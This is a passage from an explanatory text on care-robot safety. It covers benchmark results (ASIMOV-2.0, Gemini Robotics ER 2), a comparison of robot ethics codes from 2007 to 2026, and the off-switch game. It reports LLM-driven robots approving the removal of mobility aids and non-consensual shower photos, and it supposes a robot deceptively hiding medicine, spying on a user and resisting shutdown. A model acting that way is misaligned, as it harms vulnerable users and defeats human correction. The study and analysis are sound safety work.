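Engineers could instruct the planner to follow the bedroom norm, but it might not always comply. They could enforce the norm more reliably in the software that connects the planner to the robot's body. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, engineers gave the planner a few small programs, or tools, for controlling the four-legged robot Spot. With these tools, Spot could only move between places, take images, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. Engineers could design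 the image tool not to work in a bedroom, whatever the planner requested. They could also design a messaging tool to block messages to the daughter unless her mother consented.

This would not be enough for the camera, because the vision-language-action model itself needs images to move. If the woman in bed asks for a glass of water, the robot can't find her hand without looking. The engineers would have to put the check on the camera itself, and decide whether an image the robot uses briefly and then deletes counts as an image under the norm. It also matters where the images go. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Developers reach the reasoning model through Google's online service. The terms in Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* require users to keep identifiable people away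 from the robot unless those people know that Google may receive their data and have agreed to it, so the woman's consent would not cover a visiting neighbour.

Tools cannot enforce every norm either. To hide a tablet in jam, a robot only has to grasp the tablet and put it down somewhere else, and it does both many times a day for good reasons. The robot's purpose and the woman's beliefs are what make the act deceptive, and only the reasoning model has any chance of detecting them.

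No layer is reliable enough alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Layering works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If the reasoning model misclassifies the grandchild's hand as a toy, the safety controller will still limit how hard the robot squeezes it, but no other layer will detect the error if the model misclassifies the woman's silence as consent.

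### ASIMOV-2.0: noticing danger and stepping in

Because so much depends on the reasoning model, researchers have concentrated on testing its judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first ASIMOV benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, a smaller and more carefully labelled set of tests. The researchers used AI models to turn reports of real injuries treated at about 100 American hospitals into written scenarios and short, realistic videos. Five people judged each one, and the researchers discarded cases that caused too much disagreement.

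In one scenario, which could have happened in the woman's flat, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could point at him and tell his grandmother. The model had to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then predict how the robot's action would affect the risk and how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

In a separate test, the model received pictures and a statement of the robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. The researchers counted a violation if any point landed on a forbidden object.

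| Task | Material | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | The same scenarios | The same models averaged 88.7% |
| Judge what an action does to the risk | The same scenarios | Best models reached 74% |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | The same scenarios | Best models reached 66% |
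| Predict the last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | 164 pictures | Models violated them in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a dangerous situation than at predicting how an action would affect it. They also did worse on video than on text. For recognising risks, the gap between text and video was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A care robot relies on its cameras, so a model's video scores are more relevant than its text scores.

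The smaller, faster models generally scored lower than the large ones. This is a problem for robots, which often need an answer within a fraction of a second from an onboard computer. More time to reason reduced violations, especially for small models, although GPT models did not steadily improve as reasoning effort increased from medium to high.

Training also helped. Jindal and colleagues trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 examples of listing every object in a picture and marking each as allowed or forbidden before answering. They then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects. The resulting model had fewer violations than any other they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out.

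If only violations are counted, a model could score perfectly by pointing at nothing. The researchers therefore measured pointing accuracy separately, and the training did not significantly change it. Tests of the care robot's privacy check need a similar comparison, since a robot that never switches its camera on would take no forbidden pictures but would also fail to bring the tablets.

### The Gemini Robotics 2 tests of July 2026

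The models in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones do far better on similar tests. When Google released Gemini Robotics 2, it also released a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains on two safety tests. One measures whether a model respects physical constraints while it reasons about a task, and the other whether it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, copied out the figures from Google's charts:

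| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, Google's previous planner | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google's previous robot planner did much worse than two general-purpose models, so a buyer can't assume that a specialised robot model is safer. Google ran these tests on its own product, which makes them weaker evidence than outside tests, but the other companies' high scores suggest that the improvement is general.

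Hansen and Xu also report that the new planner stopped a humanoid when somebody came close and restarted it only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind warns on its safety page that a similar feature in an earlier version was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers would normally have a conventional controller with its own sensors stop the robot, and let the AI model stop it earlier if it can.

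At the same time, Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner while it directs other software. This is closer to the planner's actual job than answering questions about a picture. As Parada explains, the benchmark tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google published the scores in a separate safety report, not in the launch announcement.

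These abilities matter in the case of the refused tablets. A planner told to "make sure she takes them" should refuse to use force. It should also recognise that it cannot make a clear-headed woman take tablets she doesn't want, and ask the nurse what to do. But a planner could pass a test of this by asking too often. If the robot rang the nurse every time the woman hesitated, the nurse would soon stop answering, so a useful score has to count unnecessary questions as well as ones the planner failed to ask.

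Despite the improved results, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the planner, forbids safety-critical uses, such as healthcare. That ban very probably covers a robot that brings an elderly woman her blood-pressure tablets.

### Discrimination and unlawful orders

A robot can pass all of these physical tests and still treat people unfairly. Andrew Hundt and colleagues showed that an existing robotics program identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Hundt's team later examined the language models that now direct robots.

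Researchers tested the models for discrimination by giving them robot tasks that mentioned a person's identity. The tasks included choosing how far to stay from someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and whom to help at home. If the robot's behaviour changed when only the description of the person changed, that was a sign of direct discrimination. The models' answers did differ between groups. For example, they labelled some groups, including people who cannot speak, as untrustworthy, but did not label able-bodied people that way.

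In the other part of the study, the researchers gave the models harmful instructions in ordinary language. Several models judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to take away somebody's mobility aid, or to photograph a person in the shower without consent. Losing a mobility aid could leave the woman unable to cross the room, and photographing her in the shower would break her norm about her bedroom in an even more private place.

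The models in the study are old, and current ones would probably refuse more of the harmful instructions. The test for discrimination may stay useful for longer, because a robot can discriminate without being given a harmful instruction. A care robot might stand slightly further from one patient than from another, or check on one less often, and neither patient would be able to see the difference. People may also try to get around a robot's safeguards, so makers need to test for misuse as well as accidents.

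### Judging correctly and acting correctly

Like the first ASIMOV benchmark, most of these tests record a model's answers rather than a robot's behaviour. A robot has to notice a danger, understand it, choose an action and carry it out in time. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all four only 66% of the time.

Tests of the individual steps show that much of the failure occurs after a system has recognised a hazard. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AgentSafe, a simulated environment with 1,350 hazardous tasks and 9,900 instructions that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many AI systems perceived a hazard but did not then plan or act safely.

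Google's own figures show another drop in performance between planner and robot. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 74% when a person carried out its directions by operating the robot remotely, but 60% when a vision-language-action model carried them out. Utomo attributes the gap to the person filling in what the instructions leave out and recovering from a bad grasp. These scores measure task completion, not safety, but a safety plan also depends on the robot carrying out the planner's directions. The humanoid also picked things up from the floor in only 45.7% of attempts. If the woman drops a tablet, the planner may correctly identify the risk that her grandchild could swallow it, and the robot may still fail to pick it up.

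It might not even detect that it had failed. ER 2 correctly identified which of five stages a task had reached at a given moment in a video, from barely started to nearly complete, 57.4% of the time. That was better than any other model in Google's comparison, but a robot that locks tablets in a drawer needs to detect reliably whether the drawer is shut.

Programs that monitor a robot's plans can block actions that break an explicit rule. But *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that blocking an action also means abandoning the task, and that monitors struggle when a harmless instruction becomes dangerous while the robot is carrying it out. For example, "Bring me my tablets" becomes dangerous if a grandchild runs into the room, and a robot that merely stops may leave the tablets within the child's reach.

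A robot can also complete a task unsafely. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) therefore builds risks into tasks for a simulated robot arm and checks for unsafe actions and states even when the arm achieves its goal. By that standard, a care robot fails if it delivers the right tablets on time but holds a glass of water over an electric blanket on the way. Among newer benchmarks, *CAPSafe* (2026) tests whether actions and plans are safe in context, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems respond to risks as well as whether they understand them.

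### What a pass rate says about rare, severe harm

If a care robot that scored 97.9% in the test applies ten safety instructions a day and fails at the same rate, it will break one about every five days. Whether that is tolerable depends on which instructions it breaks, and the score doesn't show this because a splash of water and a poisoned child each count as one failure.

A high average score on ASIMOV-2.0 can hide dangerous errors. The proposed action made an injury more likely in only 41 of its 319 written scenarios. A model that approved all 41 of those actions but judged the rest correctly would score 87%, well above the best result in the study. Jindal and colleagues address part of this problem by also measuring how many of the severe risks a model detects. Makers could go further and publish every failure that might have killed or seriously injured someone.

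A robot that passes every test may still fail in use. If it passes *n* independent tests without failing, its maker can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 319 passes, the rate could still be nearly 1%. If 10,000 robots each met one comparable situation every evening, that rate would mean up to about 94 failures a night. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the maker would need about three million tests without a failure.

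This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what the robot will meet at home. ASIMOV-2.0 deliberately includes many unusual accidents, so a model may fail more often on it than in an ordinary home. A home could also contain dangers that no hospital has reported, including ones the robot creates.

Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will one day meet the standards used for conventional safety equipment, such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. For a function that runs continuously, even the lowest grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A percentage of correct answers can't be converted directly into failures per hour, but a model that misses a nearby person in 7% of test cases is not ready to be the only thing that stops a robot arm.

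A maker can often prevent the worst harms more effectively by removing the opportunity for them than by improving the robot's test score. A dispenser that releases one dose at a time, and locks when the robot puts a refused tablet back, limits how much medicine a child could find. It works without any judgement about children, and an engineer can test the lock 100,000 times in a workshop, but there is no comparable device for deciding whether a woman's silence means yes.

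## Codes of conduct for robots and for the people who make them

A code of conduct for robotics is a published set of norms that may address robots, the people who make and use them, or both. It is one way to demand features such as a locking dispenser on a care robot, which nobody has to fit unless a law, a standard or a customer requires it.

Codes differ in whom they address, whether they treat a robot as an agent, a tool, a product or a companion, what they require, and whether anyone enforces them. These differences tend to be connected, because a code that treats a robot as an agent can give it duties, while one that treats it as a product has to give those duties to a person.

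### From laws for robots to rules for people

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that a group of five, including a science-fiction writer, was drafting a robot ethics charter. The ministry wanted to stop robots from harming people and people from abusing robots. The draft described a robot as an obedient friend, helper and companion that must not hurt anyone. It required makers to protect human dignity and personal data, and users to respect robots as friends. The draft never became an official charter, although a 2008 law on intelligent robots allows the government to issue one.

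Under such a charter, the 82-year-old woman would owe her care robot some respect when she pushed its tray away. That duty makes sense only if a robot can be wronged, or if people who are rough with robots become rougher with one another. The robot's duty to obey is also a problem because the draft, like Asimov's laws, gave robots duties that no robot of the time could understand.

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, rewrote Asimov's laws for real robots:

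1. People may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and doesn't break the first two laws.

The first law now applies to people instead of the robot. The second replaces "obey" with "respond", because a robot in a public place should not take orders from every passer-by. This change could also resolve the deadlock when the daughter tells the care robot to report missed doses and her mother tells it not to. If the mother is the patient and the daughter a relative, the robot can treat their orders differently. Somebody still has to assign the roles, and the daughter may feel that paying for the robot gives her a larger role.

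### The British principles

A year later, British researchers went further and dropped laws for robots. In September 2010 two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the funders feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The funders had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing one.

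The group published five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted them with their original commentary. In brief:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
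3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

According to Bryson, the first three principles correct Asimov's three laws. Robots cannot commit murder, so the first principle prohibits people from building them as murder weapons. The second requires people to obey the law instead of requiring robots to be obedient. Asimov's robots had to protect themselves, but Bryson holds that robots have no selves to protect, so the third principle protects people from badly made robots. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build in "self defence", such as electric shocks for thieves.

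Most of the group would have preferred a complete ban on robot weapons. But armies were already using them, and members decided that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The exception for national security is therefore a political compromise, which makes the first principle a poor guide to what its writers thought was right.

### Why people and not robots are responsible

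Boden and colleagues give practical reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws. A robot can't know every way a person might come to harm, and even people are often unsure what an order means. Their main objection, though, is that the laws treat robots "as if they were people". They argue that the law should instead bind the people who design and use robots.

Bryson adds a psychological reason. The academics at the retreat agreed that the greatest moral danger of robots was their charm and how eagerly people identify with machines. A company or a government could exploit this confusion by blaming a robot when something went wrong. If a care robot let the woman fall, for example, its maker might tell her daughter that the robot had made a bad decision. Under the second principle, this could never be a complete answer, because some person chose to build, sell or use a robot that could make that decision.

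The fifth principle is meant to make it easy to find the person legally responsible for a robot. If a driverless car crashes into a house, the homeowner can trace the car through its number plate, and Bryson wants people to be able to trace any robot in the same way. The group suggested a public register, or a searchable licence for each robot that names its maker and the person who acquired it, though several people could still share the blame.

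A well-known objection is that learning robots may create a *responsibility gap*, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. If a robot learns to do something that its maker could not predict and its user could not control, it seems unfair to blame either of them. Suppose the care robot learned to report more and more about the woman because her daughter kept thanking it. The daughter was only being polite, and the engineers never programmed the robot to spy.

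The British group anticipated part of this. It notes in its commentary that designers may have to think ahead because robots can learn, that users can make robots do unforeseen things, and that existing law can divide liability among several people. This is probably enough to get the woman compensation, since the law often makes companies pay for harm without proof that anybody behaved badly. The group is less convincing about blame. It claims that a human being always has "legal and moral" responsibility when a robot breaks the law, but gives no argument that somebody always deserves moral blame. The engineers do seem to deserve some for the thank-yous, because they let the robot learn from approval without considering whose approval it would get, but other cases may be harder.

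### Whether a robot is only a tool

Tony Prescott, a professor of cognitive robotics at Sheffield, argued in 2017 that robots are not just tools, since some may have psychological capacities, even if simple ones, and people often relate to them as something more. A care robot, unlike a hammer, can learn its owner's habits and choose when to speak to her. Calling it a tool could lead its designers to overlook the attachment she may form to it.

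Bryson replies that people make every robot, so a robot is by nature an artefact. She is right, but an artefact could also be an agent in some sense. A robot that weighs health against independence is both an artefact and, in Moor's terms, an explicit ethical agent. The second principle is consistent with this. Even the Andersons, who build such agents, want people to take the blame, so the case for human responsibility does not depend on calling robots "tools".

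The principle is also partly a recommendation about what to build, though it sounds like a statement of fact. Bryson argues that because people own robots, and owning persons is plainly unethical, nobody should build a robot that is a person. She allows that engineers might one day be able to build a robot that can suffer, but compares doing so to fitting a car with faulty brakes. Someone who expects such robots to be built anyway may reply that the principles offer no guidance on how to treat them.

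Some roboticists also object to the fourth principle because they think that comforting a lonely person requires deceiving her into believing that the robot cares about her. Bryson doubts this, since people become fond of fictional characters and of objects that plainly have no thoughts, but she would settle the question by experiment. If deception did prove necessary, people could then debate whether the comfort justified it.

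The principle was the hardest to word, and it doesn't ban pretence. A robot may give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is. The worry was that a maker might claim a toy had needs to get more money from an owner who had grown attached to it. A care robot that told the woman it would be sad if she missed her tablets would be harder to judge, because it would exploit an illusion of emotion for her health rather than for profit.

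### The European Parliament and electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on liability for robots and to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could one day have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

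A company is already a legal person that can own money and pay damages, though nobody thinks it has feelings. An electronic person could similarly pay victims from a fund or an insurance policy. But people would have to put the money in, and if they put in too little, the robot's legal status might shield its maker from the rest of the claim. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, arguing that it overrated the abilities of even the most advanced robots.

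The same resolution placed ethical duties on people. Members wrote that Asimov's laws had to apply to those who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code. An annex contained a voluntary code for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The engineers' code began with four principles that are familiar from medical ethics:

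- *Beneficence*: robots should act in people's best interests.
- *Non-maleficence*: robots should not harm people.
- *Autonomy*: people should be able to make informed, uncoerced decisions about how they interact with robots.
- *Justice*: the benefits of robotics should be fairly distributed, and care robots in particular should be affordable.

Under the licences, designers had to make robots identifiable as robots and include obvious ways to switch them off. Users had to turn off video monitors during intimate procedures and could not collect or disclose personal information without the explicit consent of the person concerned.

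None of this was law. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot compel it to make one, and the Commission did not propose a robotics law or adopt the code. It announced a broader strategy for AI in April 2018 and appointed a group of experts, who published voluntary ethics guidelines a year later. The AI Act introduced binding rules in 2024. It covers AI systems generally and places its duties on the organisations that supply and use them. EU lawmakers also extended product liability to software that year. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. On electronic persons, the Parliament itself stated in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

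### A standard in Britain and a law in Germany

Most voluntary codes have little force unless another body takes up their contents. The British Standards Institution took up the British principles in BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that it published in April 2016 and has since revised. In safety engineering, a designer usually lists hazards, estimates how likely and how serious the harm from each would be, and reduces the worst risks. BS 8611 extends this method to *ethical harm*, which includes damage to people's psychological well-being and to society. Its hazards include loss of privacy and addiction to robots, and Bryson notes that it also lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human).

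For the care robot, the designer might record that the woman could come to believe the robot was fond of her, judge this likely but not very harmful, and give the robot a plainer voice. This process is more useful to an engineer than an instruction to avoid deception. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can ignore it, and a designer who follows it still has to decide how serious each harm is. The daughter would probably rate her mother's loss of privacy as less serious than her mother would. IEEE 7000 leaves similar judgements to the company.

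In June 2017 a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 ethical rules for automated driving, and a law followed within four years. The rules put human life above property and animals. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The commission also forbade setting one victim off against another, though it thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It held that dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to settle in advance.

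The commission ruled out age, rejecting one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment. A 2021 German law then made part of the commission's code binding. It requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Lawmakers could do this because the rule was specific. An inspector can check whether software uses a pedestrian's estimated age to choose a path, but would struggle to check whether a car "respects human dignity".

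Some evidence suggests that giving engineers a code of ethics to read is not enough. In 2018 researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers to make a set of ethical decisions, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery. The code made no significant difference to their answers. The decisions were hypothetical and did not involve robots, and an employer who enforced a code might get a different result.

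### China's guidelines of 30 November 2026

The two newest codes, both Chinese, appeared in the same week and partly overlap in content, but they differ in legal status. On 30 November 2026 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. The guidelines are complete, but they are not a law. *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers.

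A subcommittee of China's national committee on the ethics of science and technology wrote the codes. One of its members, Gong Ke, explains their purpose in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026). He points out that programmers can often undo a software error, but a robot's misjudgement may become a physical action that nobody can reverse.

The guidelines have five principles: putting people first, safety with human oversight, privacy with minimal data collection, fairness and inclusion, and traceable responsibility. Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, takes the first to mean that human safety comes before technical efficiency when the two conflict. The first principle also covers people's freedom to make their own decisions. Developers must collect only the data that a robot's functions require, and people bear the final responsibility for what robots do, as in the British principles.

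The more detailed requirements depend on what a robot does and whom it serves. The account by 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, includes these:

- *All robots.* A robot must carry a prominent sign that it is a robot, and developers must not make it imitate a human so closely that people mistake it for one. People must be able to take over control, and to pause, adjust or stop the robot when necessary.
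- *Robots for children, older people and disabled people.* Developers must carry out a special risk assessment and guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement.
- *Robots for long-term companionship or emotional interaction.* Developers must assess whether users could become attached or find it hard to leave, and must provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment.
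- *Highly autonomous robots that keep learning.* Developers must define which decisions the robot may make alone and the points at which a person has to confirm one.

A care robot for an 82-year-old woman would probably fall under all of these. The ban on optimising for attachment is unusual because it applies to the reward function. A developer cannot give the robot a higher score when the woman talks to it for longer. An auditor could check this in the training records, which is much easier than measuring whether she has become too attached. But a robot that complied might still learn to encourage attachment if its developers rewarded it for customer satisfaction and lonely customers were most satisfied when it kept them company all day.

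Developers must also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, and send the robot back for ethics review if necessary. This requirement addresses the maker's ability to change a robot's behaviour long after selling it, which the British principles barely mention. An update that let the care robot message relatives would add a new function, so its developers would have to consider the woman's privacy again.

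Chinese institutions already have to submit certain research to ethics committees, including work on highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's health or safety. The guidelines may gain some force if committees use them as a checklist. But the guidelines cover research and development, so they would give the woman little protection from a daughter who changed the robot's settings after delivery.

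### China's plan for a mandatory ethics standard

Two days later, on 2 December, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. Companies in China may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, so this one would have legal force if adopted. The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026), lists nine standards as projects applying for approval. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry is therefore consulting on a plan to write the standard, and the requirements could change a good deal before anyone has to meet them.

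The plan is more concrete than most finished codes. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that it includes the following:

- A humanoid would have to keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- Makers would have to limit excessive emotional companionship, and could not design a robot to induce emotional dependence.
- A user would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact.
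- One touch would turn off the robot's emotional mode.
- A robot would protect privacy automatically in private settings, and its maker would need informed consent for data, encrypt biometric records and delete stored data on time. Nobody could recover the data from a scrapped robot.
- Each robot would have a unique code that nobody could alter.

The unique code resembles the number plate that the British group wanted in 2010. The code would help investigators trace an incident to the responsible person, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. The standard would assign duties to developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. They know what is technically feasible, but they also stand to benefit from requirements that their existing products can meet.

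Some of these requirements would be easy to test. An inspector could press the switch and see whether the emotional mode stops, though the standard would have to define that mode. Otherwise, when the woman turned the mode off, the robot might drop its affectionate phrases but keep its warm voice and its habit of asking how she slept. A ban on inducing dependence is harder to apply. Someone who lives alone and talks to her robot every evening may depend on it because it manipulates her, or because nobody else visits. Telling these cases apart requires knowing about both the robot's design and her life, and an inspector would see only the design.

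Consent to intimate contact raises a problem for care robots. Helping a woman out of the bath is intimate, and a good carer asks her first. But a robot that had to wait for confirmation before touching her might also wait while she lay unconscious on the bathroom floor. The standard would need an exception for emergencies, and drafters would have to decide whether she can agree in advance to a month of baths or has to confirm each one.

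The planned standards could also conflict. Stan reports that one of the other eight would govern sensitive personal data and another the recording of data, while the rest deal with matters such as chargers, cryptography and mechanical safety. Investigators need records to find out why a robot let somebody fall, but deleting those records promptly protects the person's privacy. Unless the drafters of the two data standards work together, they may give makers different answers about how long to keep a video of the bathroom.

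The plan is part of a much larger programme. In August the same ministry published a draft guideline that called for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. 闫 (2026) reports in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* that the draft defines humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms that can perform complex tasks autonomously. The word "terminal" groups them with phones and computers, whereas the Korean charter presents the robot as a friend and companion. Yet the ethics standard is largely concerned with people who treat a robot as a companion.

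### The codes compared

| Code | Whom it addresses | What it takes a robot to be | What it mainly requires | Whether anyone enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's draft charter (2007) | Robots, makers and users | An obedient companion | Robots must not hurt people, and people must not abuse robots | No; the government never adopted it |
| Murphy and Woods's laws (2009) | People who deploy robots, and robots through their designers | An agent that works with people | High safety standards, responses suited to people's roles, smooth handover of control | No |
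| British principles (2010) | People who design, sell and use robots | A tool and a product | Compliance with the law, safety, transparency, a traceable responsible person | No, but BS 8611 incorporates them |
| BS 8611 (2016) | Designers and makers | A product with ethical hazards | An assessment of ethical risks | No; it is voluntary guidance |
| European Parliament's annex (2017) | Engineers, research ethics committees, designers and users | A machine, with "electronic person" as a future possibility for some | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, consent to the use of data | No; the Commission did not adopt it |
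| German driving rules (2017) | Makers, operators and public authorities | A technical system for which people are responsible | Human life first, and no choosing between people by personal characteristics | Partly, through a 2021 law |
| China's research guidelines (2026) | Research institutions and researchers | An autonomous machine under human control | Clear identification, human control, no optimising for attachment | Not directly; ethics committees may apply them |
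| China's planned standard (proposed 2026) | Everyone from developers to recyclers | An AI-driven terminal that people may become attached to | Constant identification, confirmed intimate contact, an emotional-mode switch | Not yet; it would be mandatory if adopted |

Since 2009, writers of codes have mostly stopped giving robots duties. They still disagree about what a robot is, but this has had surprisingly little effect on whom they hold responsible. Both the European Parliament, which could imagine a robot as a person, and the British group, which insisted that it was a tool, wrote rules for engineers.

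The table also shows that codes can share the principle of transparency but require different things. Under the British principles, a user should be able to find out what a robot is, perhaps by looking it up in a register. China's guidelines require a prominent sign on the robot, and its planned standard would require a continuous reminder. A very lifelike robot with an entry in an online register might meet the British requirement but neither of the Chinese ones.

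### One refused dose under three codes

Critics suspect that codes agree only because their principles are vague. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy but differed substantially over what these meant. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued the same year that agreement on such principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement.

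Bryson writes in a 2023 note that the five AI principles China and 49 other nations accepted in 2019 are the same as the British ones, in a slightly different order. But for them to match, she has to pair the British rule against weapons with a principle about human well-being, arguing that well-being was the unstated point of the British document. A government could accept the well-being principle and still build armed police robots, which the British rule forbids.

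The case of the refused tablets is a more exact test of these codes. The British principles, the European Parliament's annex and China's research guidelines all bear on what the robot's makers should let it do.

All three agree in ruling out a specific act, hiding the tablets in the woman's jam. China's guidelines protect people's freedom to make their own decisions, and the European code protects informed and uncoerced decisions. The British principles rule it out through the law, since a capable adult in Britain has the right to refuse treatment. Their rule against deception would not be enough, because it covers only deception about what the robot is. The European code rules it out a little less securely, because it also requires robots to act in people's best interests and doesn't rank the two principles.

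The codes give different answers about whether to tell the daughter. The European licence for users is the clearest. Under it, the missed dose is personal information, so nobody may disclose it without the woman's explicit consent, however worried her daughter is. Strictly, this also applies to telling the nurse, so the woman would have to agree before the robot recorded the refusal for the nurse.

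In their commentary, Boden and colleagues imagine a very similar case, in which a robot monitors a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. They want designers to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and her control over her own life, such as by refusing treatment, but they don't explain how. They also write that an owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. The daughter owns the robot and could claim the same supervisory role, though her mother is an adult.

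Under China's guidelines, the answer depends on two requirements, informed consent and the minimum necessary data. If the robot's function is to bring tablets, it does not need to message the daughter. If the maker sells it as a way for families to check on older relatives, reporting becomes part of its function and the data become necessary. The consent requirement should then protect the woman, as long as she, and not her daughter, accepts the terms when the robot is set up.

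The codes also differ on emotional appeals. Suppose the robot answers her refusal with "I worry about you when you don't take them." China's guidelines tell developers to guard against emotional manipulation of older people, so developers should probably remove the sentence. The British principles forbid using an illusion of emotion to *exploit* a vulnerable user, but the maker could reply that it was helping her. On this point the European annex has only its general principles and a duty to respect people's emotional needs, and the maker could cite that duty in the robot's favour.

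None of the three codes specifies how many times the woman can refuse her medicine before the robot contacts the nurse. The critics are right about the central conflict between her health and her independence, because each code names both values but leaves somebody else to weigh them. But a code that covers toys, factory arms and care robots could hardly set a number of missed doses. A standard for robots that handle medicine could require every maker to have a clinician set that number, to tell the patient what it is, and to record who chose it.

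The codes also leave a gap in what seems to be their most definite rule. China's guidelines require humans to keep final control over what a robot does, but there are three people in this flat. If the woman tells the robot to stop a call that her daughter told it to make, the rule doesn't settle which of them the robot should obey.

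## Correcting a robot that gets it wrong

Having the final say over the care robot matters little unless the robot lets people overrule it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has an incentive to resist, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. A robot rewarded only for delivering tablets would score higher with its stop button out of reach, even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

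### Why an unsure robot lets people stop it

One way to keep a robot correctable is to make it unsure what people want and have it treat their attempts to stop it as information about that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes every way of avoiding the person's decision, such as disabling the switch. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to do what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is.

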